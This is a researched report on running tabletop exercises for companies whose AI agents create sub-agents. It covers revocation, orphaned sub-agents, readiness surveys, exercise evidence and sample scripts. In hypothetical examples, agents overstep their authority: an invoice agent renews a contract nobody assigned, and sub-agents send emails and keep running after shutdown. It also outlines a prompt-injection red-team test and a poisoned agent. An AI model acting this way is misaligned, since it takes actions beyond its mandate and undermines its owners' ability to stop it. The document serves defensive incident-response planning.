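# Tabletop exercises for AI agents that create other agents in companies

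## Agents that create other agents, and what a tabletop exercise is

A tabletop exercise is a meeting in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. A facilitator describes the incident, asks the participants what they would do, and adds complications as they talk. Organisations use these meetings to check their emergency plans before they need them. Computer security teams have had official US guidance on running them since at least 2006.

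Companies can use the same method for AI agents, which now process documents, answer customers and write software. Some agents pass parts of a task to other agents, and some create new agents while they run. If the work then goes wrong, staff have to find out which agents are still running, whose permission they are using and who in the company can stop them. In a tabletop exercise, staff meet to check whether they could do this.

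### What an agent is

An agent is a language model run in a software loop so that it can plan, use tools and act on real systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available, and observes the result before the next round. The loop lets an agent change its approach when an attempt fails, which is not possible with a single prompt and answer. Reid and colleagues use "plans" for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about whether the model has a mind.

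The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions, such as a database search or an email, and feeds the results back to the model. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that a request is allowed. Without a mail credential, an agent with a mail tool can draft a message but not send it. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), what an agent can reach depends on the environment it runs in and the credentials and tools it can use. The harness may add restrictions, but OpenAI warns against assuming that it confines the agent.

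### Handing work over and creating a new worker

Suppose a sales director asks an agent for a one-page briefing on each of forty customers whose contracts are up for renewal. The agent needs the contract terms, so it sends a request to an agent that the company's legal department already runs to look up contracts. The legal department installed this second agent, and someone there is responsible for it. It has its own login, which the IT department can find and disable.

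To save time on the forty remaining briefings, the director's agent starts forty new agents. It gives each one a customer's name and a short instruction, and lets them all read the customer database and the director's mailbox with the access tokens it already holds. Each new agent runs separately, with its own working text and its own course of action. Twenty minutes later, most of them have finished and stopped running.

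Both halves of the story involve delegation, but only the second involves spawning, which is when a running agent creates a new one. An agent that creates or directs another is a parent agent, and the other is its sub-agent. The delegation chain runs from the person who gave the task through every agent that passed part of it on. The originating principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the whole chain acts, in this case the sales director acting for the company. Chains can be longer than this one, since any of the forty agents could create a sub-agent of its own unless the harness forbids it.

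In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues asked people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The exception was programming, where commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The forty briefings are therefore closer to what a company's programmers use than to what its sales department uses, although little would have to change for the sales department to use similar systems.

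### Working credentials without an owner

Before the legal department's agent went live, somebody had to install it, name it and request access for it, and that setup leaves records. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of every agent deployment that lists its accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The forty sub-agents didn't go through this setup. Nobody requested them, so they have an owner only through the parent agent. They are also missing from the inventory, because it lists deployments and not the copies that a deployment starts for twenty minutes. If they all use the parent's tokens, the customer database still gives them access because the tokens are valid, but the logs don't identify them separately.

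Permission inheritance means that a sub-agent receives some or all of its parent's access. This usually causes trouble when somebody has to investigate. Suppose one of the forty agents emails a customer the prices that a competitor pays. The mail log shows only the director's account, which all forty were using. Reid and colleagues write that a company can lose the link between an agent and an accountable person when credentials are shared, when agents serve many people without a record of who asked for which task, or when identity systems never tied the agent to an owner. They recommend identifiers that distinguish each running copy of an agent, and they consider the technology for this mature.

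A separate inventory entry for each of forty short-lived sub-agents would be of little use. It seems more workable for the parent agent's entry to state what agents it may create, how many, and with what access, so that the parent's owner is responsible for the sub-agents too.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The risks it lists include privilege escalation (an actor gaining more access than intended) and gaps in accountability. TechInformed, a trade publication, noted in its coverage that some of these systems can create sub-agents without continuous human intervention.

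### Identity and authority

Identity is who is acting, and authority is what that actor may do and for whom. A human employee's identity is usually a good guide to their authority, because most people know roughly where their job ends and ask when they are unsure. An agent's identity is a less reliable guide to what it may do.

OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The agent's login is genuine, the vendor may be on the approved list, and the amount may be below the payment limit, so the renewal could pass every check on identity, vendor and amount. It would still be unauthorised, because it commits the company to a contract and nobody gave the agent that job. A limit tied to the task could catch it, together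 with an approval point, where an action waits for a decision by someone or something independent of the agent.

The question of what an agent is authorized to do comes up at every link in a delegation chain. The director asked for briefings, but her mailbox token also allows sending, so a sub-agent that holds the token can send email even if nobody intended it to. Reid and colleagues say that a created agent should generally get a subset of its parent's permissions, which is called scope attenuation. They also note that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as already approved, so agents further down a chain may not question a mistake about authority made near the top. OpenAI wants every access request to include who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, with evidence that another system can check.

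Blast radius is the harm an agent could still do once all enforced controls have worked. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send anything on its own through that route, but it has still read the sensitive records. For a parent agent that can create sub-agents, it makes sense to measure the blast radius of the whole chain, because forty sub-agents with the same token could send many unwanted emails rather than one.

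### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

At eleven o'clock the sales director notices that customers are answering emails she never wrote. She calls IT, which stops the agent. Stopping an agent ends the running program, while revocation withdraws the agent's authority, for example by cancelling its tokens. OpenAI treats these as separate operations, and either can succeed while the other fails.

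If stopping the parent agent is the only action taken, some of its sub-agents can keep running because they are separate processes. A sub-agent that keeps running after its parent has been stopped is called an orphaned sub-agent. The tokens also still give access to the database and the mailbox. Even if every sub-agent had stopped with the parent, a token already sent to another service might remain valid, and anyone with a copy could use it.

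Now suppose IT cancels the database token but leaves every agent running. The agents can't read any more customer records, but the sub-agents can keep writing from the records they have already copied into their working text. The emails keep going out because the mailbox token is a separate credential. The mail service may still send any batch it has already accepted, whatever IT does to the agent.

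Revocation can also look more complete than it is. If a company switches an agent off in the central service that issues tokens, the agent gets no new tokens, but its old ones stay valid until they expire or someone cancels them. If a system checks permission only when a task starts, revoking permission midway has no effect on that task, which is why Reid and colleagues want revocation during a long chain to interrupt the agents at work. Revocation that also reaches every agent further down the chain is called cascading revocation. To stop agents, Reid and colleagues propose that a parent pass the shutdown signal on to its sub-agents, and that each agent's life have a time limit in case it is orphaned. The time limits are necessary because a parent that has crashed cannot pass on a signal.

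A responder who reports "we've shut it down" leaves several questions unanswered. OpenAI lists four tasks for responders: stopping the agents, revoking their credentials, observing what they did, and understanding what data they sent and received.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

Two American guides supply most of the standard vocabulary. The first is *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* by Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), which NIST, the US standards agency, published as Special Publication 800-84. The second is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a doctrine for emergency exercises of every kind. Both are older than today's agents, but HSEEP is still in use. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, lists February 2020 as the latest revision on its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* page,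 and the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) requests public comment on the programme's documentation.

Grance and colleagues describe a tabletop exercise as a discussion of two to eight hours in a classroom, with no equipment deployed. Planning takes at least a month, or three for a large exercise. A facilitator leads the discussion and a data collector records it. In HSEEP, the people who respond to the scenario are called players, and evaluators who know the field observe them. Grance and colleagues suggest separate exercises for senior managers and operational staff first, because their responsibilities differ, and then a joint exercise to see whether the two groups coordinate. They seat people away from their teammates.

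The participants should be the people with a role in the emergency plan. For an incident with spawned agents, listing them may expose a gap before the exercise starts. For example, the plan might name an owner for the sales agent but nobody who can cancel its tokens.

The facilitator works from a guide that contains the scenario and a list of questions, and the players get a shorter version. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) includes an instruction not to share it with players because it reveals the scenario. Grance and colleagues prefer short scenarios because they found that participants given a long one spend their time dissecting the story instead of working on the objectives. This advice is probably even more important for exercises about agents, because engineers can spend an hour debating whether a given model would really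 have sent the email in the scenario.

An inject is a piece of new information that players receive during an exercise. Grance and colleagues give the example of a message that the vehicle with the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. Each inject has a set time, a sender, a recipient, a means of delivery and a text. Both guides formally use the term for exercises in which people carry out their duties, and in a tabletop Grance and colleagues have the facilitator add further questions. The term also works for tabletops, where the facilitator gives out the injects. For the sales agent, an inject might read: "It is 11.20. IT stopped the agent at 11.05. The customer database shows three hundred new reads since then, under the same token." The players then have to say who would see the log of those reads, what they would conclude from it and who may act.

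HSEEP calls for facilitators to remind players that they are deciding in a no-fault environment. The reminder is useful because an administrator who admits to not knowing how to cancel a token reveals a gap in the company's response.

Immediately after the discussion, participants hold a debrief, or hotwash, to talk about what went well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need changing. Grance and colleagues use the two words for the same meeting, but in HSEEP the hotwash is for players and the debrief is a separate meeting for facilitators, controllers and evaluators. The after-action report then records the background, observations and recommendations. HSEEP adds an improvement plan that gives each corrective action a responsible party and a deadline, and recommends tracking every action until it is complete. Evaluators compare what happened with what the plan required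 and look for the root cause of any difference. For example, they might observe that nobody revoked a token and find that only a contractor had the right to revoke it.

### Drills, functional exercises and red teams

A major limitation of a tabletop exercise is that participants describe their responses without carrying them out. If the identity team says it would revoke the token within five minutes, the discussion moves on, and nobody learns whether the revocation would work.

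A drill can settle that. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* defines a drill as a coordinated, supervised activity, usually to validate one specific function in a single organisation. The identity team would use the real console to cancel a token made for the drill, then time how long a test agent kept its access. A functional exercise is broader. Grance and colleagues describe staff performing their duties in a simulated operational environment for several hours to several days, while controllers feed them events. They use the word "test" only for systems. A test uses measurable criteria to establish whether a component works, for instance after someone cuts its power.

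In red teaming, testers attack the system itself. For example, they might hide an instruction in a customer's email that tells the sales agent to create a sub-agent and forward the contract file. Reid and colleagues recommend adversarial tests like this to find out whether agents leak data. They recommend running the tests for as long as the real tasks take, and checking the messages between agents and what the agents write to memory. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which a discussion cannot do, but it may show little about how the company would respond, especially if the staff on duty never hear of it.

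Grance and colleagues recommend training people in their roles first, then holding a tabletop, and only then running a functional exercise. OpenAI's advice for agents starts at a later stage, with response drills. It says companies should run these before they give an agent broad autonomy, including one drill on a compromised capability and one on an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The older order still has some merit here, because a company that has not decided who may revoke a sub-agent's token will learn little from timing how fast somebody does it.

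## Who rehearses AI incidents, and whether exercises help

Most security teams have never held an exercise for any kind of AI incident. The main figures come from the 2026 State of Cybersecurity survey, published on 22 September by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance. More than 1,800 security professionals answered, 494 of them in Europe. Hinton (2026), in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, reports that 64% of all respondents had run no AI incident exercise, compared with 71% of the Europeans, which implies about 61% outside Europe.

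*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the 71% without naming a region. It also reports that 3% of organisations have mature, formal runbooks (step-by-step instructions) for AI incidents and that 30% have not begun to address their response. Those two figures are probably also European, because others in the article, such as the 60% of respondents who had contributed to AI policies, match Hinton's European column and not the worldwide one.

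Worldwide, 8% of respondents hold AI exercises regularly, 17% include AI incidents in broader cyber exercises, and 16% plan to start. Those planning to start are presumably among the 64% who have held none, since the four figures add up to more than 100%. If so, about a quarter of the respondents' organisations rehearse AI incidents in some form.

Few of those rehearsals are likely to involve delegation. Hinton reports that 24% of AI-related exercises cover sensitive data exposed through AI systems, 23% cover AI-enabled phishing and fraud, and 21% cover misuse of generative AI by employees or insiders. An agent could cause the data exposure, but none of the three scenarios requires one agent to pass work to another, so a team could rehearse them all without discussing who can stop a sub-agent.

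The respondents also don't represent companies in general. For the 2024 edition, ISACA sent the survey to about 39,000 people who held its security management certificate or had "security" in their job title. About one in twenty completed it, and ISACA warned against treating them as representative of IT security. If ISACA recruited the same way in 2026, the survey largely missed companies with no security specialist, which probably rehearse less. Respondents may also have differed on whether, for example, a phishing drill with a cloned voice counts as an AI incident exercise, and neither Hinton nor Mascellino quotes the question.

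### Plans for stopping AI systems

A second ISACA survey asked people working in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology about shutting down AI systems. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and that 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident.

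Some of that 56% must be auditors and privacy specialists who would never halt anything themselves, and a colleague may know the answer. A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find out, since it puts them in the same room. The 12% may be too high for companies whose agents create other agents, because a company could truthfully report a tested shutdown process that stops a parent agent but leaves its sub-agents running.

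Other surveys found the same gap between having a plan and being able to use it. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* covers a 2026 survey of 600 senior IT security decision-makers. Of their organisations, 99% had a formal incident response plan, but 73% of respondents said they would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. That survey was about cyberattacks in general. For AI, Hinton cites a survey of 3,200 decision-makers in twelve countries, in which 39% said their response and recovery plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems.

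All of these surveys have sponsors with something to sell. Sygnia, which ran the first of the two, is an incident response firm, and Cohesity, which commissioned the second, sells data backup and recovery. ISACA is less obviously commercial, but it sells certificates and owns the CMMI Institute. Mascellino notes that when ISACA released the September results, its chief strategy officer pointed to the institute's AI maturity model as a benchmark. Every sponsor therefore benefits when readers conclude that they are unprepared, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

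Insurers could push companies to rehearse AI incidents, because they already ask applicants for cyber insurance about response plans and the frequency of tabletop exercises. But Hinton points out that insurers wrote those questions for conventional incidents. A company that rehearses a ransomware attack every year can answer them well without having discussed an AI system.

### What practitioners fear about connected agents

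AI governance professionals worry about delegation. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts in large companies that were expanding their use of agents, and combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's experts for their time and insights.

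One interviewee, a governance professional in healthcare, described how someone without clearance for patient records can get access to them through an agent. Suppose a hospital analyst who is allowed to read patient records builds an agent to answer questions about them. The agent runs under her login. She shares it with a colleague in billing, who has no right to see the records. He asks the agent which patients missed an appointment after a cancer diagnosis. The agent queries the database, which checks the analyst's login and returns the names, and the agent passes them on to him.

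The database has enforced its rule correctly. It never received the colleague's login, so it never checked his clearance, and it logged only a query by an authorised analyst. If the hospital discovers the leak, it can't stop it by cancelling the colleague's database access, because he has none. Someone has to unshare the agent or restrict what it can read, and the hospital's response plan may not specify who. Elsayed and Jones also consider replacing the colleague with a second agent that has lower clearance, in which case the records can travel further before a person reads them.

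Elsayed and Jones use "permission inheritance" to mean that an agent receives the access of the person who built it. A sub-agent that inherits access from its parent agent adds another step. When they write that companies "spawn" thousands of agents, they mean that employees build agents with tools that need little programming. The agents described in their interviews are therefore more like the legal department's installed agent than the sales director's forty short-lived sub-agents.

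The interviewees also worried that a company's agent might deal with another firm's agent that has access to a further party nobody at the company has authorised, or that an agent might keep giving itself tasks with no clear human owner to stop it. One practitioner asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are active. Some also wanted maps of the connections between agents, and records of the permissions an agent held when it made a decision. As a test, a facilitator could ask the players to produce each of these documents during the exercise.

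Ten interviews can show that informed people have these fears, but not how often the feared events happen. The healthcare interviewee was describing what could happen, not a particular incident. In the survey of executives, about 80% rated automated safeguards that block agents when they break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. These answers show what the executives want, not what their companies have. They are also convenient for a seller of governance software, and the paper goes on to propose an "agent card", a summary of an agent's owner, access and connections that such software could generate automatically.

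### How researchers judge an exercise

Most of the research on whether exercises improve later responses to incidents comes from emergency medicine. Researchers there often use the Kirkpatrick model, which sorts the effects of training into four levels: participants' reactions (such as whether they found the day useful), learning, changes in behaviour at work, and better results for the organisation. If a team feels well prepared after a tabletop exercise, that is evidence of effects at the lower levels only.

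In *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) reviewed thirteen studies of tabletop exercises about large accidents and attacks. They added a category for performance during the exercise, such as how accurately paramedics sorted the injured on paper. A study could count in several categories.

| What the researchers measured | Studies, out of 13 |
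| --- | --- |
| Participants' reactions | 10 |
| Learning | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour afterwards | 2 |
| Results for the organisation | 3 |

Even the two studies of later behaviour used undemanding measures. The evidence in one, from Sweden, was that participants later took jobs such as preparedness coordinator for their department. The other tracked hospital staff who later responded to a bombing. Only one of the thirteen studies was a randomised trial, and it retested its paramedic students after a week.

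Evaluations of exercises have long relied on participants' opinions. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) draws lessons from 31 exercises with American health departments between 2003 and 2006, using material that included participants' self-evaluations, evaluation forms and after-action reports. Such material can be good for exposing gaps in a plan, but it cannot establish that the next response will go better. If three participants each believe that one of the others will call the laboratory, the exercise has found a real problem, however confident they rate themselves.

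### Performance inside cybersecurity exercises

Cybersecurity research has measured even less. For *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) examined 140 papers and found 14 that met their criteria. Three of the 14 assessed participants, and one of those three was about facilitators' mistakes. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported a specific research method for doing so. In two of those six, the evaluation consisted of the trainees' reflections and a discussion afterwards with the designers and facilitators.

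One of the fourteen papers proposed a way of scoring trainees. Exercise designers define in advance what good behaviour looks like for each goal, and observers record whether the players' actions are timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective. For an exercise about agents, a company might decide beforehand that players should ask for a list of running sub-agents before they declare the incident over, and record whether anybody does.

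The most detailed measurements come from *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 76 learners, mostly students, in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The teams played incident responders for about 90 minutes on a web platform that delivered the injects and logged every action. Each exercise had up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious network address, and the researchers recorded which ones each team completed.

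The researchers wanted to know whether teams did better when their communication matched the kind of thinking a task required. Three coders rated the teams' emails on a scale that runs from remembering a fact, through applying a known procedure, to judging under uncertainty and creating something new. The researchers compared the highest level in the emails with the level the milestone required. An exact match scored 0, a neighbouring level 1 and anything further away 2.

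Each additional point of mismatch was associated with 35% lower odds of completing the milestone. For a team with a 50% chance, that would mean a drop to about 39%. But the mismatch score and the level of the emails together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The scoring was also flawed because it gave a 2 to any milestone without an email, and many of those were simple tasks that needed none. A statistical model using the text of emails and logs predicted success better, and would rank a completed milestone above a failed one about 80% of the time.

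This is measured performance, so it is more informative than a satisfaction form, but its use for companies is still limited. Borchers and colleagues did not compare trained teams with untrained ones, so they cannot say whether the exercises taught anyone anything, and they did not study how the students handled real incidents. They also left out what team members said aloud to one another, which is most of what happens in a conventional tabletop exercise.

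### A real emergency two months later

The best evidence on whether exercises help in a real emergency comes from Manchester, where health services happened to rehearse their response to an attack with hundreds of casualties shortly before a real bombing. They held two exercises a week apart in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. Exercise Socrates was an operation-based exercise in which staff distributed simulated patients to hospitals in real time after an imagined suicide bombing and gun attack at the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

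Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed healthcare staff who had responded to that attack or to one of two in London the same year. Of the 86 who answered, 79 had responded in Manchester. The researchers compared the 36 who had attended a recent exercise with the 50 who had not.

Those who had attended felt better prepared by their training, with an average rating of 3.61 against 3.06 for those who had not, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. They rated their own performance on the night at 4.06, against 3.94 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they rated their organisation's command and communication. About nine in ten people in both groups said they were clear about their main role.

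The exercises may have done more than give people confidence. Both groups rated themselves highly, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. They also worked side by side, and one consultant recalled colleagues who had missed the exercises saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If the people who had practised helped the others, comparing the two groups would hide part of the benefit.

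The interviews contain more specific evidence. One responder had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and did so on the night. In the weeks between the exercise and that night, staff had fixed small problems with the blood supply. The plan for distributing casualties among hospitals was still in development, and one interviewee said the health services would not have dared to use it without the results of Exercise Socrates. These are recollections, but general optimism could more easily explain a rating than a changed decision about an operating theatre.

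Of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates, a hands-on exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended the tabletop. The comparison is rough because the tabletop was mainly for commanders, while most respondents had worked in operational roles, and because Socrates closely resembled the attack that followed. Still, the results give companies a reason to follow a tabletop exercise with a drill.

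Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That is too strong, because they relied on what staff reported and did not independently measure treatment times or patients' outcomes. Prashanth and colleagues more carefully treat Manchester as a single uncontrolled observation that cannot establish cause, and they leave open whether the benefit depended on how recent the exercises were.

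*Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* describes a similar coincidence, in which a real outbreak began just after a period of training. The professionals involved thought the response had gone well because they had met one another in the training. Companies could plausibly benefit in the same way, since the owner of a sales agent may never have met the person who can cancel its tokens.

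Hospitals have to wait for a disaster to learn whether an exercise worked. Prashanth and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as repeating a scenario later or periodically auditing how staff make decisions. A company with agents can test an exercise more easily because it can stage the incident on a test system. It could choose half of its on-call teams at random, take them through a tabletop exercise, and wait two months. Then it could start a test agent with ten sub-agents, tell every team that something is wrong, and time how long each one takes to find all ten and revoke their access. With six or eight teams the result would be rough, but it would measure the response directly, unlike a survey or confidence rating.

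## Published exercises and how they are run

A company can rehearse an AI agent incident by starting from a published script. Several are free, and the better ones include roles, timed injects and questions to ask after each inject. No public script appears to cover a company whose own agent creates another agent, so companies with such agents have to adapt a script written for a simpler scenario.

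### CISA's exercises with AI companies

In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency.

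The scenario had three modules and centred on an email-filtering agent that somebody had poisoned, or corrupted through its data. The government players joined late and lacked the company players' background knowledge. With this setup, somebody has to decide what the newcomers need to know. A company could copy it by keeping the person who can cancel an agent's tokens out of the room for the first half hour. The facilitator could then time how long the others take to explain which tokens they want cancelled.

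CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* focused more on how organisations work together than on how one company controls an agent. The objectives on its web page are mostly about sharing information between companies and government and improving their response plans. The results were meant for a playbook on collaboration during AI security incidents. A second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. CISA planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024 but published it in January 2025.

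Other organisations can reuse the first scenario, which is on the series page. The page has no after-action report for either exercise, so they can't learn from the players' mistakes.

*Thoughts*, a first-hand blog post by an AI security practitioner, praises the exercise but calls "information sharing" too broad a problem. The practitioner would rather ask what each organisation is missing, and suspects that companies withhold information because sharing it seems too risky, not because they lack a channel. The post also questions whether AI security incidents differ from other security incidents, since existing procedures may handle them well enough.

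Security teams have dealt with self-copying software for decades in the form of computer worms. Worms are intruders, but a company's agent may create sub-agents with the company's permission and valid credentials. Security software is therefore unlikely to flag them, and the response team may have no list of what to look for.

### Agents as defenders and opponents

More recent exercises with US officials have given agents different roles. On 27 April 2026, the Army brought 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise called AI TTX 2.0. It aimed to speed up the adoption of agents for cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, designed the scenario around a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map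 out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that participants examined how agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks.

The exercise led the Army to consider giving agents more autonomy, especially in wartime. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes plans for a "risk continuum" policy on when agents could act with less human involvement. That is reasonable to discuss after a scenario with constant attacks and slow human responses, but the same executives might have asked for more approvals if the scenario had been about a defensive agent that cut off the wrong network. Companies that use an exercise to set approval rules should therefore include one inject where waiting for a person causes harm and another where acting without a person does.

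In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise on a Taiwan crisis with members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the custom agent that played Beijing. The organisers had trained this agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Each side spread a limited number of tokens across ten targets, such as ports, railways and the credentials of logistics staff. When the American team left commercial logistics software undefended, the agent attacked it.

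CSIS concludes that an adaptive opponent made the game more realistic. Company exercises usually have a fixed list of injects, which makes them easier to run and to compare from year to year. An agent could still help with planning, for example by suggesting how the incident might get worse after each likely decision by the players.

### A support agent with an old credential

The most detailed public scripts about agents in ordinary companies come from Synergetic Solutions, a firm that also offers to run exercises for clients. It published two in late 2026, both with the same ground rules. No one is blamed or graded. Some reports in the story turn out to be wrong, but the narrator never misleads the players. Players keep their own incident response plan open and answer with the people, tools and plans they have today, so they can't rely on a monitoring system due next quarter. Their decisions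 set no precedent, so a chief executive can discuss switching off a product without committing to it.

Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is set at Ferncliff Bookings, an invented company of 35 people that sells reservation software to hotels and hostels. The company's agent, Harbor, reads support tickets, drafts replies and makes a few routine changes itself, such as correcting a guest's name. Its credential can read and change every customer's records. Under company policy, such credentials are supposed to expire after 90 days, but nobody put Harbor's on the replacement list. Harbor has been live for eight months, so the company has missed at least two replacements.

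The six players are the chief executive, the heads of engineering and product, the support lead, and two engineers, one of whom owns Harbor. The story starts at 08:15 on a Wednesday, when a hotel complains that six of its reservations changed overnight. The changes are recorded under Harbor's name in the change log.

| Minutes in | What the players learn | What they have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
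| 10 | Harbor made 214 changes for 19 customers, all under one ticket from a twentieth customer | Whether to stop Harbor, and who accepts the disruption |
| 20 | If a request to the internal system names no customer, the system returns data for all of them | Whether they know enough to call this a bug |
| 30 | Four more hotels have noticed changes, and two have guests arriving today | Who tells the hotels, and how to explain it |
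| 45 | The company that supplies Harbor's model announced an update the evening before | What evidence they need before blaming the update |
| 60 | Harbor's credential was in use almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed, to export every customer's guest records | Who else held the credential, and whether the hotels need a new explanation |
| 75 | A second credential has the same name, and a departed contractor's account created it eleven days ago | Whether to revoke both, one or neither first, and what to save beforehand |
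| 90 | The chief executive asks whether the guest records have left the company | Whether this is a data breach, and who determines that |

For the first 45 minutes, the players get one plausible explanation after another: a cleverly worded ticket, a bug, a model update. None of them accounts for the export. If a team blamed a bug when it spoke to the hotels at 30 minutes, it now has to correct that statement, possibly with guests already at the front desk.

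The team discovers the export only when the head of engineering asks for the internal system's access log. Until then, they rely on Harbor's own action log, which can't show what somebody else did with the same credential. This difference would matter even more with sub-agents. A parent agent's log might show the instructions it gave, while the customer database's log would show what every holder of the token read. But if the database log recorded only the credential's name, it might not distinguish Harbor's use of it from the contractor's.

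The decision at 75 minutes is the hardest. Revoking both credentials stops further access but may end the best chance of finding out who is using them. The script leaves the answer open. With every customer's guest records at risk, waiting longer than it takes to copy the logs would be hard to justify, and the team should know in advance how long copying takes.

In the story, the contractor left in the spring, but the contractor's account stayed active because someone had created it outside the company's normal login system. Months later, it produced a new credential. A sub-agent could likewise keep its access after its parent agent has gone, although nothing in the story creates an agent.

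A facilitator could make the script about spawning by changing only two injects. At ten minutes, the players would learn that Harbor had created nineteen sub-agents, one for each affected customer, and that stopping Harbor did not stop them. At 75 minutes, they would learn that Harbor had requested the second credential for its sub-agents. It would also help to ask the players what has to happen before anyone switches Harbor back on. The injects don't cover this, and OpenAI advises companies to document it for every agent in production.

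### Outside agents and a missing decision-maker

Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026) deals with agents the company does not own. Copperleaf Digital, a fictional 22-person agency, hosts websites for twelve clients on one shared platform. Every site has a scratchpad for contributors' notes and a citation tool, which fetches the title and a short summary of any page a contributor links to. Contributors a client has marked as trusted can change which sources the tool may fetch from.

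Four people are at the table: the founder, the head of delivery, a platform engineer and a client success employee. The security contractor named in the response plan as the person who switches off a shared feature is absent. She works for Copperleaf two days a week.

The first sign is a routine cost alert. Traffic on one client's site is four times its usual level. The engineer writes "bots again" and goes back to other work. Twenty minutes later, the team suspects a rival agency of copying content, and the engineer drafts a block for the whole platform. The players decide who may approve a change that affects all twelve clients, and what to save from the logs first. The block works for eleven minutes before the visitors return, disguised as home users in several countries, and start probing the settings pages.

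Seventy minutes into the exercise, the client success employee does her weekly review of a library cooperative's site. Two days earlier, a trusted account had changed the citation tool to fetch whole pages and added an address nobody recognises to its list of sources. Nobody remembers approving the account as trusted. The players have to choose between reversing the change and leaving it in place for study.

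At 85 minutes, the engineer wants to switch off the citation tool everywhere. The contractor is unavailable, the founder is in a sales meeting with her phone off, and three clients need the tool for launches that week. The facilitator asks who can decide and whether the players' plan names a substitute.

This is the inject most worth borrowing. *One breach, please, and make no mistakes* (Kramarz, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, gives as its first recommendation rehearsing a response plan with named owners and decision authorities. Copperleaf has a named decision-maker but is still stuck, because its plan depends on one part-time contractor answering the phone. A facilitator can test any company's plan the same way, by asking the person it names to leave the room just before the others need a decision.

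Next, a moderator finds the scratchpad on another client's site full of notes that read like a list of tasks being worked through. Two of them mention the unknown address from the library's settings. The players have to decide whether this is the same incident, and whether to delete the notes, hide them or keep them as evidence. At 130 minutes, the engineer finds that the tool has fetched pages from inside Copperleaf's own network. The log records which requests succeeded but not what they returned. The engineer also can't tell whether one operator, several or none is responsible.

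At 160 minutes, the library cooperative's director asks whether members' names, home addresses and payment status left through the tool, and wants a yes or no before a board meeting the next morning. The log shows that the tool twice succeeded in fetching the address that serves the membership directory, but that doesn't justify either answer. An honest reply would be that the tool reached the directory and Copperleaf can't show that the contents stayed inside.

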